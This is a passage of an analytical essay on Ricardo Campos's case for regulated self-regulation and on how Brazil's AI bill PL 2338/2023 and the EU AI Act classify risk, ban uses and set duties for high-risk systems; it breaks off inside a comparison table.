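# Ricardo Campos on Brazil's AI Bill (PL 2338/2023) and the EU AI Act

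## Ricardo Campos, the Brazilian bill and the European law

Ricardo Campos is a Brazilian jurist who teaches at Goethe University Frankfurt and works on data protection, digital services and AI regulation. Brazil's Congress has often heard him as an expert on digital legislation. Its largest pending project in that field is PL 2338/2023 ("the bill"), a general law on AI that the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 and sent to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the bill sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and places the heaviest duties on the most dangerous uses it permits. Campos voiced doubts about that method before either text was final. He argued instead for what German administrative lawyers call regulated self-regulation, in which private bodies write and run detailed rules within a framework that the state sets and supervises.

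### Campos's career and his record on AI

Campos earned his master's degree and doctorate at the Frankfurt law faculty, where he now teaches data protection, the regulation of digital services and public law. He lists two prizes in *Infraestruturas de computação em nuvem e soberania digital*, a set of slides on cloud computing. He won the Werner Pünder prize in Germany in 2021 for work on the regulation of digital services, and the European Academy of Legal Theory's European Award for Legal Theory in 2022. He also practises law. In 2022 he was a partner at the firm Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof and a director of the Legal Grounds Institute, which takes part in Brazilian debates on technology policy. By 2025 he headed the Legal Fronts Institute.

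Campos has sometimes drafted legislation himself. At a Senate hearing on 16 October 2025, he said that Senator Alessandro Vieira had once asked him to draft a bill and had then introduced practically the text he supplied, according to the Senado Federal's verbatim record, *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). That bill was the start of the ECA Digital, Brazil's law on protecting children online. The hearing concerned a reform of the Civil Code, which Campos had also helped draft as a member of the commission of jurists that proposed it. The reform includes a new book on digital law with a chapter on AI. He described his part as bringing in the best practice from around the world for each chapter.

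Campos had a smaller role in the AI bill. In 2022 the Senate set up a separate commission of jurists to prepare a general AI law. Campos was not a member, but he appeared before it once as an invited expert, on 13 May 2022, by video from Frankfurt. He was one of six speakers on the last of its twelve panels, which dealt with regulatory tools that leave room for innovation. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) contains his full statement, in which he promised that his institute would send the commission concrete proposals for wording.

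The statement is limited evidence of his views on either law because it dates from May 2022, when the bill did not exist and the EU Act was still a proposal under negotiation. Web searches for his name found no article, interview or testimony in which Campos discusses PL 2338 itself or reacts to the Senate's December 2024 vote. Any account of what he thinks of the bill's prohibited uses, its duties for high-risk systems, the rights it grants or its choice of supervisor is therefore an inference from his general arguments.

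The 2025 hearing nearly filled that gap. Laura Porto, rapporteur for the digital book of the Civil Code reform, told the senators that nothing in the AI bill was inconsistent with the reform's chapter on AI. Campos spoke next and did not discuss the bill in his opening statement. He raised credit scoring, where firms reduce a person to a number computed from data about them. He said the commission had not had time to deal with it and asked for at least a minimum rule on which data such scores may use. This call for a binding limit on a specific practice is slightly at odds with the more permissive tone he had taken three years earlier.

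### Risk-based regulation, and why Campos doubted it

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties on uses of a technology that could do more harm. Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke on the same panel as Campos for Ibrac, an institute for competition, consumer and trade law, explained why a general AI law needs some form of it. Such a law covers systems that may have only AI in common, such as one that picks an advertisement for a website and one that uses facial recognition to find crime suspects. It would be unreasonable to put the same burden on both, so somebody has to assess the risk at least roughly before deciding which rules apply.

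Caitlin Mulholland, a professor of civil law at PUC-Rio who spoke that morning on liability, proposed measuring the risk by the probability that a known danger leads to damage and by the severity of that damage. Severity includes how many people the damage could reach.

Bruno Magrani, president of Zetta, an association of financial technology companies, described how Brazil's central bank treats new financial firms. A firm that handles very small volumes does not need to ask for authorisation, and requirements rise as the firm becomes more important to the financial system. Magrani wanted AI requirements to be graduated in the same way, with regulation confined to high-risk uses.

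Developers of higher-risk systems usually have to write an impact assessment, which sets out the system's risks and benefits and the measures taken against the risks. Mattiuzzo thought this helped the state, because the developer knows the system and the regulator would struggle to get the same information. She also conceded that an assessment is expensive to produce, and concluded that the law should require one only where the potential impact justifies it.

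Campos based his objection on that expense. He called AI a typical case of state regulation under uncertainty and said that sorting by risk is hard to apply to start-ups, which may consist of two people or grow out of a small rural hospital. A start-up that must complete a preliminary risk assessment before trying something new in a high-risk field, such as health or air traffic, may never begin, while an oil company would be barely affected by the same requirement. He proposed a private agency with state backing that would run a pool to take over these preliminary reports for small start-ups, perhaps with a ceiling on the capital of eligible firms.

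As evidence, he cited a then recent study of the effects of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the law had led to the withdrawal of about a third of the available apps. Campos acknowledged that Europeans may be glad to lose apps that do not meet European standards. The figure is weaker evidence for his purpose than it looks, because a count of withdrawn apps does not separate useful products from abandoned or abusive ones. It does show that a data law can remove a large share of the products in a market.

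He also said that the EU had invested 1.5 billion euros in AI in 2021, a tenth of the American figure, and suggested that this might help explain why Europe is keen to regulate digital services. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, objected that money concentrated in a few companies is different from technological progress, and asked for a comparison of patents. Mattiuzzo answered that, as far as she knew, Europe also trailed the United States and China in reports on patents.

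In her second point, Aranha addressed the core of the start-up argument. She said that a high risk is high whoever creates it, and that small firms deserve special treatment, but never if it compromises health, safety or human rights. Mattiuzzo and Magrani replied to her, but Campos did not speak again.

Her objection does not apply to his pool, which would change who pays for an assessment but would still produce one. It does apply to his claim that regulation of the start-up market must accept certain unknown risks. Hours earlier, Mulholland had told the commission that under the precautionary principle, a risk nobody yet understands should count as high or even lead to a ban. Neither of them offered a test for telling tolerable unknown risks from intolerable ones, which a law that sorts uses by risk needs.

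### The bill's course through Congress

Campos told the commission that Brazil did not have to be the first country in the world to regulate AI, and that it might help to slow the global race to do so. Three earlier bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021, were already before Congress, and the commission's task was to draft a text to replace them. It first met on 30 March 2022, with the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva in the chair (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023) lists the commission's rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, as a member of the Frankfurt law department where Campos teaches, so he was not the only source of German influence on Brazil's debate.

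The commission's draft became the basis for PL 2338, which Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced in May 2023. On 15 August that year, again on Pacheco's initiative, the Senate created a temporary committee to examine its pending AI bills together with the jurists' final report. The committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes of the Liberal Party, eventually presented a substitute, a complete new version of the text.

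A dispute over speech held up agreement at the end. The government and the opposition disagreed about passages of the substitute that required AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. According to Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, the two sides reached a bargain, Gomes removed some of the passages, and on 5 December 2024 the committee approved the remaining text by symbolic vote, in which the parties agree beforehand and individual senators' votes are not recorded. The plenary declared the bill urgent the same day but still had to vote on its substance, because the committee's decision was non-terminative, meaning that it did not settle the matter for the whole Senate.

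The plenary took up the bill on 10 December. The committee's substitute was itself number 199 in the series of amendments, and the Senado Federal's record of the bill shows senators still filing more on the day of the vote, including number 244 from Eduardo Girão. Party leaders also filed a request that day for a special session to debate the bill. The Senate nonetheless approved the text, again by symbolic vote. Congresso em Foco, a news site that covers Congress, named three senators who spoke against it: Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Cleitinho. Because there was no tally, the approval is good evidence of a deal among the parties but not of how many senators liked the text.

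The approved text creates the SIA, a national system for AI regulation and governance coordinated by Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD. Brasil de Fato (2024) also reported that copyright was among the biggest concerns around the vote, and that a group of popular artists came to the Senate to follow it.

In the Chamber of Deputies, the bill went to a special committee, which held twelve public hearings between May and September 2025. According to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research association, 33.1% of the speakers from the second hearing on came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society, and 15% from the technical and scientific community, to which an academic like Campos would belong. The study did not examine the quality of what the speakers said, so its figures measure access to the committee but cannot show influence on its text.

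The committee's rapporteur, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report by June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. In the same week Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, postponed the vote because, he said, the proposal could advance only after talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Under the constitution, if the Chamber amends a bill that began in the Senate, the bill returns to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes. Without the Senate's prior consent, much of what the deputies had added could be rejected there.

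The Chamber then left the vote until after the October 2026 general elections. Ribeiro was campaigning in August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported his argument that Brazil must not miss its chance in the new digital economy. By October, 37 other proposals were attached to the bill for joint consideration.

### The European timetable

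The EU was ahead of Brazil at each stage. Its institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, a year before the Brazilian Senate voted, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers build into many products, since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the remaining provisions, including the duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as employment and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date in that text was 2 August 2027.

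In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the dates for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply once those standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The high-risk dates set in 2024 are therefore unsafe to rely on without checking the amended law.

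*Between Innovation and Risk* (Corrêa Neto, Corrêa and Bollmann, 2025), which compares the Act with the Brazilian bill, also found that supervision under the European model was still difficult to put into practice. Campos warned in 2022 that the state regulator lacks knowledge of the applications it regulates. The late standards are consistent with that warning, but they could equally be the result of an ambitious schedule.

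## Campos's case for regulated self-regulation

Campos turned his 2022 warning about the regulator's lack of knowledge into a general theory in his chapter *A Necessary Cognitive Turn in Digital Constitutionalism* (2025). He argues that lawyers who write about digital technology concentrate on values and neglect how the law obtains the knowledge needed to apply it. The state cannot supply that knowledge alone because private firms hold most of it. Regulated self-regulation is a way to get it from them.

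The chapter is also the only known work in which Campos discusses PL 2338. He goes through four articles of a Senate committee draft, so readers do not have to infer his view of those articles.

### Values without knowledge

Digital constitutionalism applies constitutional values and rights to digital technology and to those who control it. Campos takes his main description of it from the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste. Celeste argues that digital technology has upset a constitutional balance by threatening fundamental rights and shifting power, and that legislators, courts and others respond with "normative counteractions" meant to restore it. Some of these are statutes, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and which Giovanni de Gregorio sees as a reaction to new digital powers. Others are private, such as the Oversight Board that Meta created in 2019 to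 review its content moderation.

Campos repeats two criticisms of the school. Pereira and Keller doubt that the idea of a constitution should cover legal forms so unlike those that shaped modern constitutionalism. Trindade and Antonelo call the concept a crutch that adds nothing to constitutionalism as lawyers already know it. His own objection, which does not depend on either of these, concerns the knowledge needed to apply a norm. An official enforcing a ban on discrimination, to take an example that is not his, must also know how to test a hiring system for it and what a workable safeguard would look like. Campos calls this knowledge the cognitive dimension of law and thinks it is gaining weight over the normative one as society digitalises.

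The objection applies more to the theory than to the laws associated with it. Bachur points out in *Vanishing Normativity?*, a chapter of the same volume, that the Digital Services Act sets up procedures for disclosure and negotiation and focuses on collective patterns instead of individual conduct. The Act, which de Gregorio counts as digital constitutionalism, therefore already does part of what Campos finds missing.

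Campos supports his claim that the state lacks knowledge by drawing on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of systems, such as law, politics and the economy, that each follow their own logic. In the 1990s Luhmann doubted that law and politics centred on the nation state could keep their old role in a society reshaped by technologies that cross borders. Campos adds that digitalisation has widened the gap in knowledge between the state and private society, and that the state's great challenge is therefore to create procedures that generate the knowledge needed to apply the law. As Campos presents them, Luhmann's doubts concern the reach of national law as much as the state's lack of knowledge, so they support Campos's claim about that lack but do not by themselves show that such procedures are the solution.

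As a concrete example, Campos cites a Washington Post report on Chinese officials' first meeting with companies about regulating algorithms. The officials reportedly showed little understanding of the technical details, and the company representatives resorted to metaphors and simplified language. Campos concludes that relying on the state alone to set AI standards can harm innovation. One meeting is weak evidence for that, and he also says China has the strictest AI rules of any country, so its officials' limited understanding did not stop them from regulating. The meeting does show that officials who need to learn may depend on what companies choose to tell them.

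Regulated self-regulation belongs to a sequence of legal models that Campos set out in an earlier essay with Georges Abboud. One model concentrates lawmaking in the state's political system, and another has constitutional courts weigh abstract principles against each other. Campos and Abboud consider both insufficient and favour "proceduralisation", which keeps elements of each but relies on procedures that bring the state and private actors together. Campos follows the constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm in regarding regulated self-regulation as the most advanced form of proceduralisation.

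### How the mechanism works in data protection law

Campos's main example is certification under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR. A firm that wants to show it handles personal data properly applies to a certification body, which must prove its competence to be accredited. Data protection authorities supervise the body's work. The certification body checks the firm against approved criteria and reviews compliance regularly. The certificate lasts at most three years and does not reduce the firm's own legal responsibility. Campos thinks this keeps the sector-specific knowledge and flexibility of self-regulation while closing its usual gaps in accountability. He describes the scheme's design but offers no evidence that certified firms treat data better.

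In 2022 Campos had used a different part of the GDPR, Articles 40 and 41, which cover codes of conduct. An industry association drafts a code, a data protection authority approves it, and an accredited body monitors the firms that sign up. His example was a scheme for cloud services run by Scope Europe, an accredited private body. He called it the first official case in the world and thought it worth copying in Brazil.

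Campos says little about how this knowledge reaches the state, although his argument depends on it. Presumably an industry that drafts a code has to write down how its systems work and which safeguards it considers reasonable, and monitoring adds a record of what goes wrong. Bruno Magrani of the fintech association Zetta described a similar process at the 2022 hearing. When a person sends money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, the receiving institution may keep the sender's Pix key even though the sender is not its customer. If the data leak, it is unclear which institution should notify whom. Zetta had started a working group on the question with the central bank and had approached the ANPD, so the authorities were learning about a gap in the rules from the firms that had encountered it.

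Brazil's general version of the mechanism is Article 50 of the LGPD. It allows firms that process personal data to write rules of good practice, alone or through associations, on matters such as complaints, security, technical standards and internal monitoring. Under paragraph 3 the ANPD may recognise and publish these rules, but the law gives no criteria for doing so. Campos, citing work by T. M. Hahn on codes of conduct, reports that firms underuse the mechanism because they do not know how it would operate. Even academics have shown little interest in it. Certification is even less developed, since the LGPD mentions seals and certificates only as a basis for transferring data abroad. Campos suggests that the ANPD could accredit certifiers to audit firms, which would require new ANPD rules or an amendment to the law.

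### What he recommended in 2022

Campos's testimony of 13 May 2022, in the Senado Federal transcript, already contains most of the theory. He told the commission of jurists that AI differs from data protection because it is an economic product as well as an object of regulation, so a law on AI has to consider innovation alongside rights. He wanted the law to regulate a process rather than a finished product, since AI can enter a supply chain or a social relationship at many points. Rules for a particular product could come later, depending on its impact on society. He said this view was central to the German debate, especially among critics of the European approach.

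Campos placed regulated self-regulation between a European tradition of universal rules and an American one of sectoral rules. He also compared it to the German constitutional lawyer Peter Häberle's idea of opening the interpretation of the constitution to individuals. Society, he said, would now likewise take part in producing standards for each sector. The comparison is generous, because the standards he had in mind would come from companies and their sectors, a much narrower group than Häberle's citizens.

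Campos used medicine to show what was at stake. Researchers used to start with a question and investigate it case by case. Now they can collect as much data as possible, let algorithms find relations in it and begin their clinical work at the points that stand out. He thought Brazil's ethnic diversity could make it a pioneer of therapies developed this way. He concluded that, under uncertainty, the law should favour models centred on generating knowledge over closed models with concrete objectives.

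In the chapter, Campos keeps his diagnosis but is much less wary of regulation. In 2022 he cited the GDPR both as a source of good examples and as a warning, because apps had left the market. By 2025 he treats it as a model for other laws. He no longer proposes a pool to write preliminary risk reports for small start-ups, or says that regulation must accept certain unknown risks. He still acknowledges that evaluations may be too expensive for small companies, but offers only unspecified "innovative approaches" to the cost. These changes make his position easier to reconcile with a binding AI law, but it offers less to the start-ups he discussed at such length in his testimony.

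### The Brazilian draft

Campos compares Brazilian AI policy to a pendulum. The policy began with a national strategy and Bill 21/2020, which mostly stated principles, and then swung to PL 2338, which in his view adopts many of the EU Act's rules. He presents the Senate committee's substitute as an attempt to find a middle course.

Campos does not give the date of the draft he read. Senator Eduardo Gomes's office presented one on 24 April 2024, according to ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024). *Parecer Inteligência Artificial*, an opinion from IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, covers another, dated 4 July, which also had provisions on codes of conduct and self-regulation. His article numbers may therefore differ from those in the text the Senate approved.

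Campos calls the draft's approach to self-regulation "remarkably integrative and cooperative" and criticizes none of the four articles described here. Article 40 makes self-regulatory bodies and accredited certification bodies members of the SIA, the national system for AI governance, which Campos likens to the GDPR's use of certification. Under Article 41, the coordinating authority may issue binding rules together with other regulators, including rules on certifying high-risk systems. Under Article 43, the authority must promote codes of conduct and may carry out audits or order independent ones, which Campos thinks will keep the codes from becoming mere formalities. Article 44 requires a public consultation before the authority adopts any rule.

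Campos says in passing that the authority has full powers to make rules and impose sanctions in sectors that have neither their own regulator nor an accredited self-regulatory organisation. This wording suggests that accreditation could displace some of the authority's power. Estela Aranha pointed out at the 2022 hearing that only ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies, so the choice across most of the economy could be between the central authority and a private body.

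The approved text kept at least the outline of this arrangement. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) lists state bodies, self-regulatory entities and experts as the SIA's members. BrazilCham, a Brazilian-American chamber of commerce, says the bill encourages self-regulation and codes of good practice. Campos would probably welcome these provisions, given his praise for the draft.

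### The European counterparts

Campos says less about the EU Act. He credits the EU with trying to define AI flexibly and to consider its risks without over-regulating. In a note, he refers to critics who object to regulating under uncertainty in the middle of an industrial revolution. He observes that the Act does not provide for voluntary quality seals. The European Commission had proposed them for low-risk AI in a 2020 White Paper. Participation would have been optional, but providers would have had to meet EU-wide requirements before using the seal.

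Campos relies here on the White Paper and the 2021 proposal for the Act, so he leaves out several provisions of the 2024 text that come close to his model. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct under which providers of systems that are not high-risk voluntarily apply some of the high-risk requirements. Article 56 provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office organises the drafting, developers and outside experts can contribute, and a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies with the law. This is nearly what Campos means by regulated self-regulation, and it offers a stronger incentive to join than Article 50 of the LGPD.

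For high-risk systems, the EU relies on technical standards written by private standards organisations. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Independent certification plays a smaller part than one would expect from Campos's theory. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, the provider checks its own system, and outside bodies are involved mainly in biometrics. If the Brazilian authority made wide use of its power to require certification, Brazil's law would be closer to his model than the EU's is.

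Both laws also provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new systems under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Campos writes only that the authority's oversight would allow controlled innovation, but sandboxes seem to suit his theory, since regulators can watch a system at work before they settle the rules for it. The EU Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox and generally gives small firms free access. It also protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith.

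Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy organisation, told a hearing on self-regulation on 4 September 2024 that Brazil's draft gave firms no great incentive to use a sandbox, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado complained at the same hearing that the draft applied even to systems still being tested, when developers expect to find faults, whereas the EU Act exempts that phase.

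Magrani had raised a more basic problem in 2022, that a sandbox usually admits only a few selected firms and the selection process itself discourages innovation. On the same panel, Norberto Andrade of Meta described an alternative called policy prototyping, in which companies apply a draft rule to their own products before legislators adopt it. Meta's programme had tested a draft risk assessment procedure this way with ten European AI companies. Campos did not take up the idea, but it directly addresses his concern because it produces knowledge about the rule as well as the technology.

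### Capture, weak sanctions and little use

The obvious danger is capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. If firms know more than the authority, the authority has to judge their proposed rules using information the firms supply. Certifiers also have a conflict of interest when they depend on fees from the companies they assess. Campos does not discuss capture by name, but he can point to the draft's independent audits, public consultations and provision for anonymous complaints as safeguards. Consultation helps only if outsiders can see who asked for what. Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio told the 2024 hearing that the Senate had released the contributions to its own consultation on the bill only after a freedom of information request.

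Audits need an authority that can understand the results. Marcela Mattiuzzo said in 2022 that flexible instruments require a public counterpart with technical competence and real powers, and Reisman likewise said that regulators have to be educated about AI. So regulated self-regulation requires regulators to already have some of the knowledge it is supposed to generate. Campos's argument still holds if checking a rule takes less expertise than writing one, which is plausible for a security standard but much less plausible for a judgment about acceptable bias.

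Sanctions are another weak point. Campos himself cites a 2022 study by D'Angelo and colleagues, which found that codes of conduct for AI generally lack measurable criteria and audits. Mattiuzzo noted that the codes' effect depends on how far firms engage with them, and that regulators can help by announcing that they will consider compliance in sanction proceedings. Campos can reply that he wants private rules inside a framework of state enforcement, and that the draft gives the authority power to punish. He can also draw on Bachur, who argues that the criminal-law model, which attaches a penalty to a defined act, is not enough for systems that work by inference. Yet the Digital Services Act, one of Bachur's examples of the newer approach, still backs its procedures with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

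The most damaging evidence against Campos's case is his own Brazilian example, Article 50 of the LGPD, which firms have hardly used. He blames the lack of clear criteria for recognition. He may be right, but there are other possible explanations. D'Angelo and colleagues warn that firms may see voluntary rules as a competitive disadvantage and that having many different seals confuses companies and consumers. Reisman asked for the AI bill to treat adherence to a code as a sign of good faith, but the LGPD already counts good-practice policies in a firm's favour when the ANPD sets a penalty, and firms still rarely use Article 50. Campos could have tested his explanation by looking at the uptake of certificates under the GDPR, which does provide for approved criteria, but he does not make the comparison.

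## How the two laws classify risk and what they require of high-risk systems

Campos's codes and certificates would operate within binding duties, which under both laws depend on the AI system's risk class. The laws differ on who decides the class and on how extensive a company's duties are when it only uses a system someone else built.

Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* set out a full substitute for the Brazilian bill on 3 December 2024. The committee approved it two days later, after some cuts and one late addition. According to the official record of the bill, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the plenary adopted no further amendment and changed only the wording of Article 44. The committee's version, as described in Zanatta and Rielli's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (2024), has the same prohibitions and the same twelve high-risk uses as the substitute,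 so the Senate approved those lists. Article numbers below follow the substitute.

### How a system gets its class

Pacheco's original bill, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023), required the supplier of every AI system to assess its risk before release. Article 12 of the substitute makes this preliminary assessment voluntary for developers, distributors and deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system in their own name or for their own benefit). Gomes explained that he made this change to respect and encourage economic freedom. Carrying out the assessment counts as good practice, which can help a company if the authorities later penalise it. The assessment remains compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative systems.

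In 2022 Campos objected to preliminary risk assessments because a start-up required to write one might never begin. The assessment is no longer compulsory, which removes much of that objection, although there is no evidence that his testimony led to the change. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a network of Brazilian digital rights groups, wants the assessment to be compulsory again. It argues that this could not harm innovation, because the bill exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The exemption weakens Campos's point, since a start-up could build and try out a product before assessing it. But the exemption does not include tests in real conditions, and a small hospital could hardly test a diagnostic system any other way.

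The assessment is also only partly voluntary. A sector authority, such as the regulator for health or telecommunications, may demand one, and high-risk duties apply whether or not the company has assessed its system. A compulsory assessment would matter most for companies that wrongly believe their systems are not high-risk. These companies do not currently have to write down their reasons for that belief.

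News reports disagree about the number of risk classes in the bill. Vilela counts four: excessive, high, medium and low. The bill defines only excessive and high risk, and puts every other system in a third, unnamed class. Some requirements still apply to that class. For example, systems that generate text, images or sound must include an identifier showing where the content came from.

People usually describe the EU Act as having four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The "limited" level covers systems with specific transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under existing EU law, or because it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

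Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment somebody else will make. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under the 2024 text, a developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system before selling it.

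Brazil's exemption is shorter and looser. It covers AI that serves as an intermediary technology without influencing a result or decision, and AI that performs a restricted procedural task. It has no exception for profiling, and a company can rely on it without documenting why. A company that wants certainty may send the sector authority a reasoned petition with its preliminary assessment.

### Who may change the lists

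The SIA, Brazil's planned system of AI regulators, may classify more uses as high-risk. It must consider the probability and severity of harm and rely on at least one of eleven criteria, including effects on vulnerable groups, whether the harm is reversible and how hard the system is to audit. Public participation and a regulatory impact analysis must come before any addition. Sector authorities then specify which applications count as high-risk in their fields, and the ANPD publishes a consolidated list.

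Gomes defended the open list by arguing that a closed one would go out of date and give an unfair advantage to companies in unlisted sectors with equally dangerous systems. He accepted that regulators needed limits, so they must consult the affected industries and provide a transition period before new duties apply. According to Zanatta and Rielli, an attempt to weaken the power to add uses to the list failed.

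The European Commission can also change Annex III, but it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the member states' governments can block the change. In both systems, new prohibitions need new legislation. Pacheco's draft would have let the Brazilian authority extend the list of banned uses as well.

The Brazilian arrangement is closer to Campos's theory because regulators would learn about applications from the sectors that use them. The authorities may also accredit private bodies that help companies classify their systems. Campos would presumably approve of these provisions, but he has not commented on them.

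### Prohibited uses

Both laws ban AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour or exploits their vulnerabilities. Brazil's ban covers a manipulative system only if its purpose is to cause such behaviour, but covers a system that exploits vulnerabilities if that is its purpose or effect. Zanatta and Rielli think the ban covers chatbots that imitate characters and encourage users to harm themselves. They may be reading it too broadly, because the developer of a companion chatbot would deny that this was its purpose.

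Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result. Brazil prohibits it only for public authorities, whereas the EU ban also covers private companies. The EU also prohibits three practices that Brazil does not: building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images, inferring traits such as political opinions from biometric data, and recognising emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Brazil classes emotion recognition as high-risk.

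Brazil's bill also bans systems that help produce or spread child sexual abuse material, which the EU Act as adopted in 2024 did not separately prohibit. Its ban on autonomous weapons has no EU counterpart, but would mainly affect the police and private users because Article 1 of the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence.

Brazil's bill also bans predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour. The EU prohibits such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. But the Brazilian high-risk list still includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences from personal profiles. Pacheco's draft had treated both practices as high-risk, and the Senate moved one to the prohibited class without removing the overlapping entry. A police force could therefore argue that a system is lawful under one article while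 its critics call it illegal under another.

Real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition on live street cameras, shows the same mixture of a broad ban and broad exceptions. The EU prohibition concerns law enforcement, while Brazil's covers anyone who uses such a system in a publicly accessible space. The Brazilian exceptions allow its use to:

- gather evidence in a criminal case, if a judge has approved it beforehand, there are reasonable signs that the person was involved, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not minor;
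- find victims and missing people, or respond to a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety;
- catch someone in the act of a crime punishable by more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
- recapture fugitives, or enforce arrest warrants and restrictive measures ordered by a court.

The EU exceptions cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, serious and imminent threats including terrorism, and suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, and national law must permit it. Brazil's bill requires prior approval of each specific use only when the purpose is to gather evidence. Brazil's exception for arrest warrants is its widest, because a city with many outstanding warrants could use it to justify scanning crowds continuously. But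 the bill requires each use to be proportionate and strictly necessary, which gives courts some basis for stopping that.

### The high-risk lists

The two high-risk lists overlap on critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, emergency calls, justice, policing and border control. Brazil's list also includes autonomous vehicles and medical applications. The EU treats medical AI as high-risk mainly through its medical device rules, and leaves vehicles largely to separate vehicle safety law.

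Only the EU's high-risk list includes systems meant to influence elections, systems that set prices for life and health insurance, and systems that allocate tasks to workers according to their behaviour. Credit scoring is on the EU's list and was on Pacheco's, but it is not on the list the Senate approved. A regulator could still bring some lending decisions under the entry on access to essential private services. Campos asked the Senate in 2025 to set at least a minimum rule for credit scoring.

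The bill also lost protections for workers in its last weeks in the Senate. On 28 November, according to Zanatta and Rielli, Gomes deleted provisions on mass layoffs and on workers' participation in impact reports, as the National Confederation of Industry had requested. On 3 December he took AI used by internet applications off the high-risk list. He called the entry too generic and said the bill must never restrict freedom of expression.

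On 5 December the committee went further and accepted an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério that Gomes had rejected two days earlier. The amendment, *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, leaves rules on the circulation of online content, including AI that moderates or recommends it, to specific legislation. This probably prevents the SIA from restoring recommendation systems to the list by regulation. The substitute also had a criterion that let regulators add uses that threaten "the integrity of information". The dispute reported by Brasil de Fato centred on that phrase, so the criterion may have been dropped in the bargain.

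Frazão (2024), in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil*, reports the criticism that the broad categories on these lists, such as health and education, cover both too much and too little, especially when someone misuses a legitimate technology. Frazão, who was a member of the commission of jurists, defends its choice. In her view, companies need precise descriptions of the uses covered, and classifying systems by how people use or misuse them would cause endless disputes over interpretation.

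Her defence fits Pacheco's 2023 draft better than the Senate's text. That draft listed health applications without qualification. The Senate's text covers them only when there is a "relevant risk" to physical and mental integrity, and covers student selection only when AI is a determining factor. These conditions should exempt harmless systems, but they bring back the disputes she wanted to avoid.

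In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes the more basic criticism that parts of the EU Act are not really risk-based, because they do not weigh risks against benefits, draw little on empirical evidence and put systems into categories fixed in advance. The Act requires the Commission to consider benefits when it changes Annex III, but a developer cannot avoid the high-risk classification by showing that its system does more good than harm.

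Brazil's bill addresses part of this criticism by allowing regulators to consider expected benefits when they add high-risk uses and by requiring impact assessments to cover benefits as well as risks. It does not address the point about evidence, because its list of twelve high-risk uses was also drawn up in advance. Assessing every system individually would require far more information from companies, which Campos thought start-ups could not afford to provide.

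### What developers, distributors and deployers must do

Brazil's bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment before a high-risk system enters the market, with regular updates afterwards. The assessment focuses on fundamental rights and must judge whether the safeguards work. A company may combine it with the data protection report that the LGPD can require. The conclusions go into a public database, subject to trade secret protection. A public body must stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks the assessment finds. The bill does not explicitly set the same rule for private companies.

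The table compares the main duties. The EU Act calls the developer a "provider".

| Duty | Brazilian bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Developer or deployer, depending on its role | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
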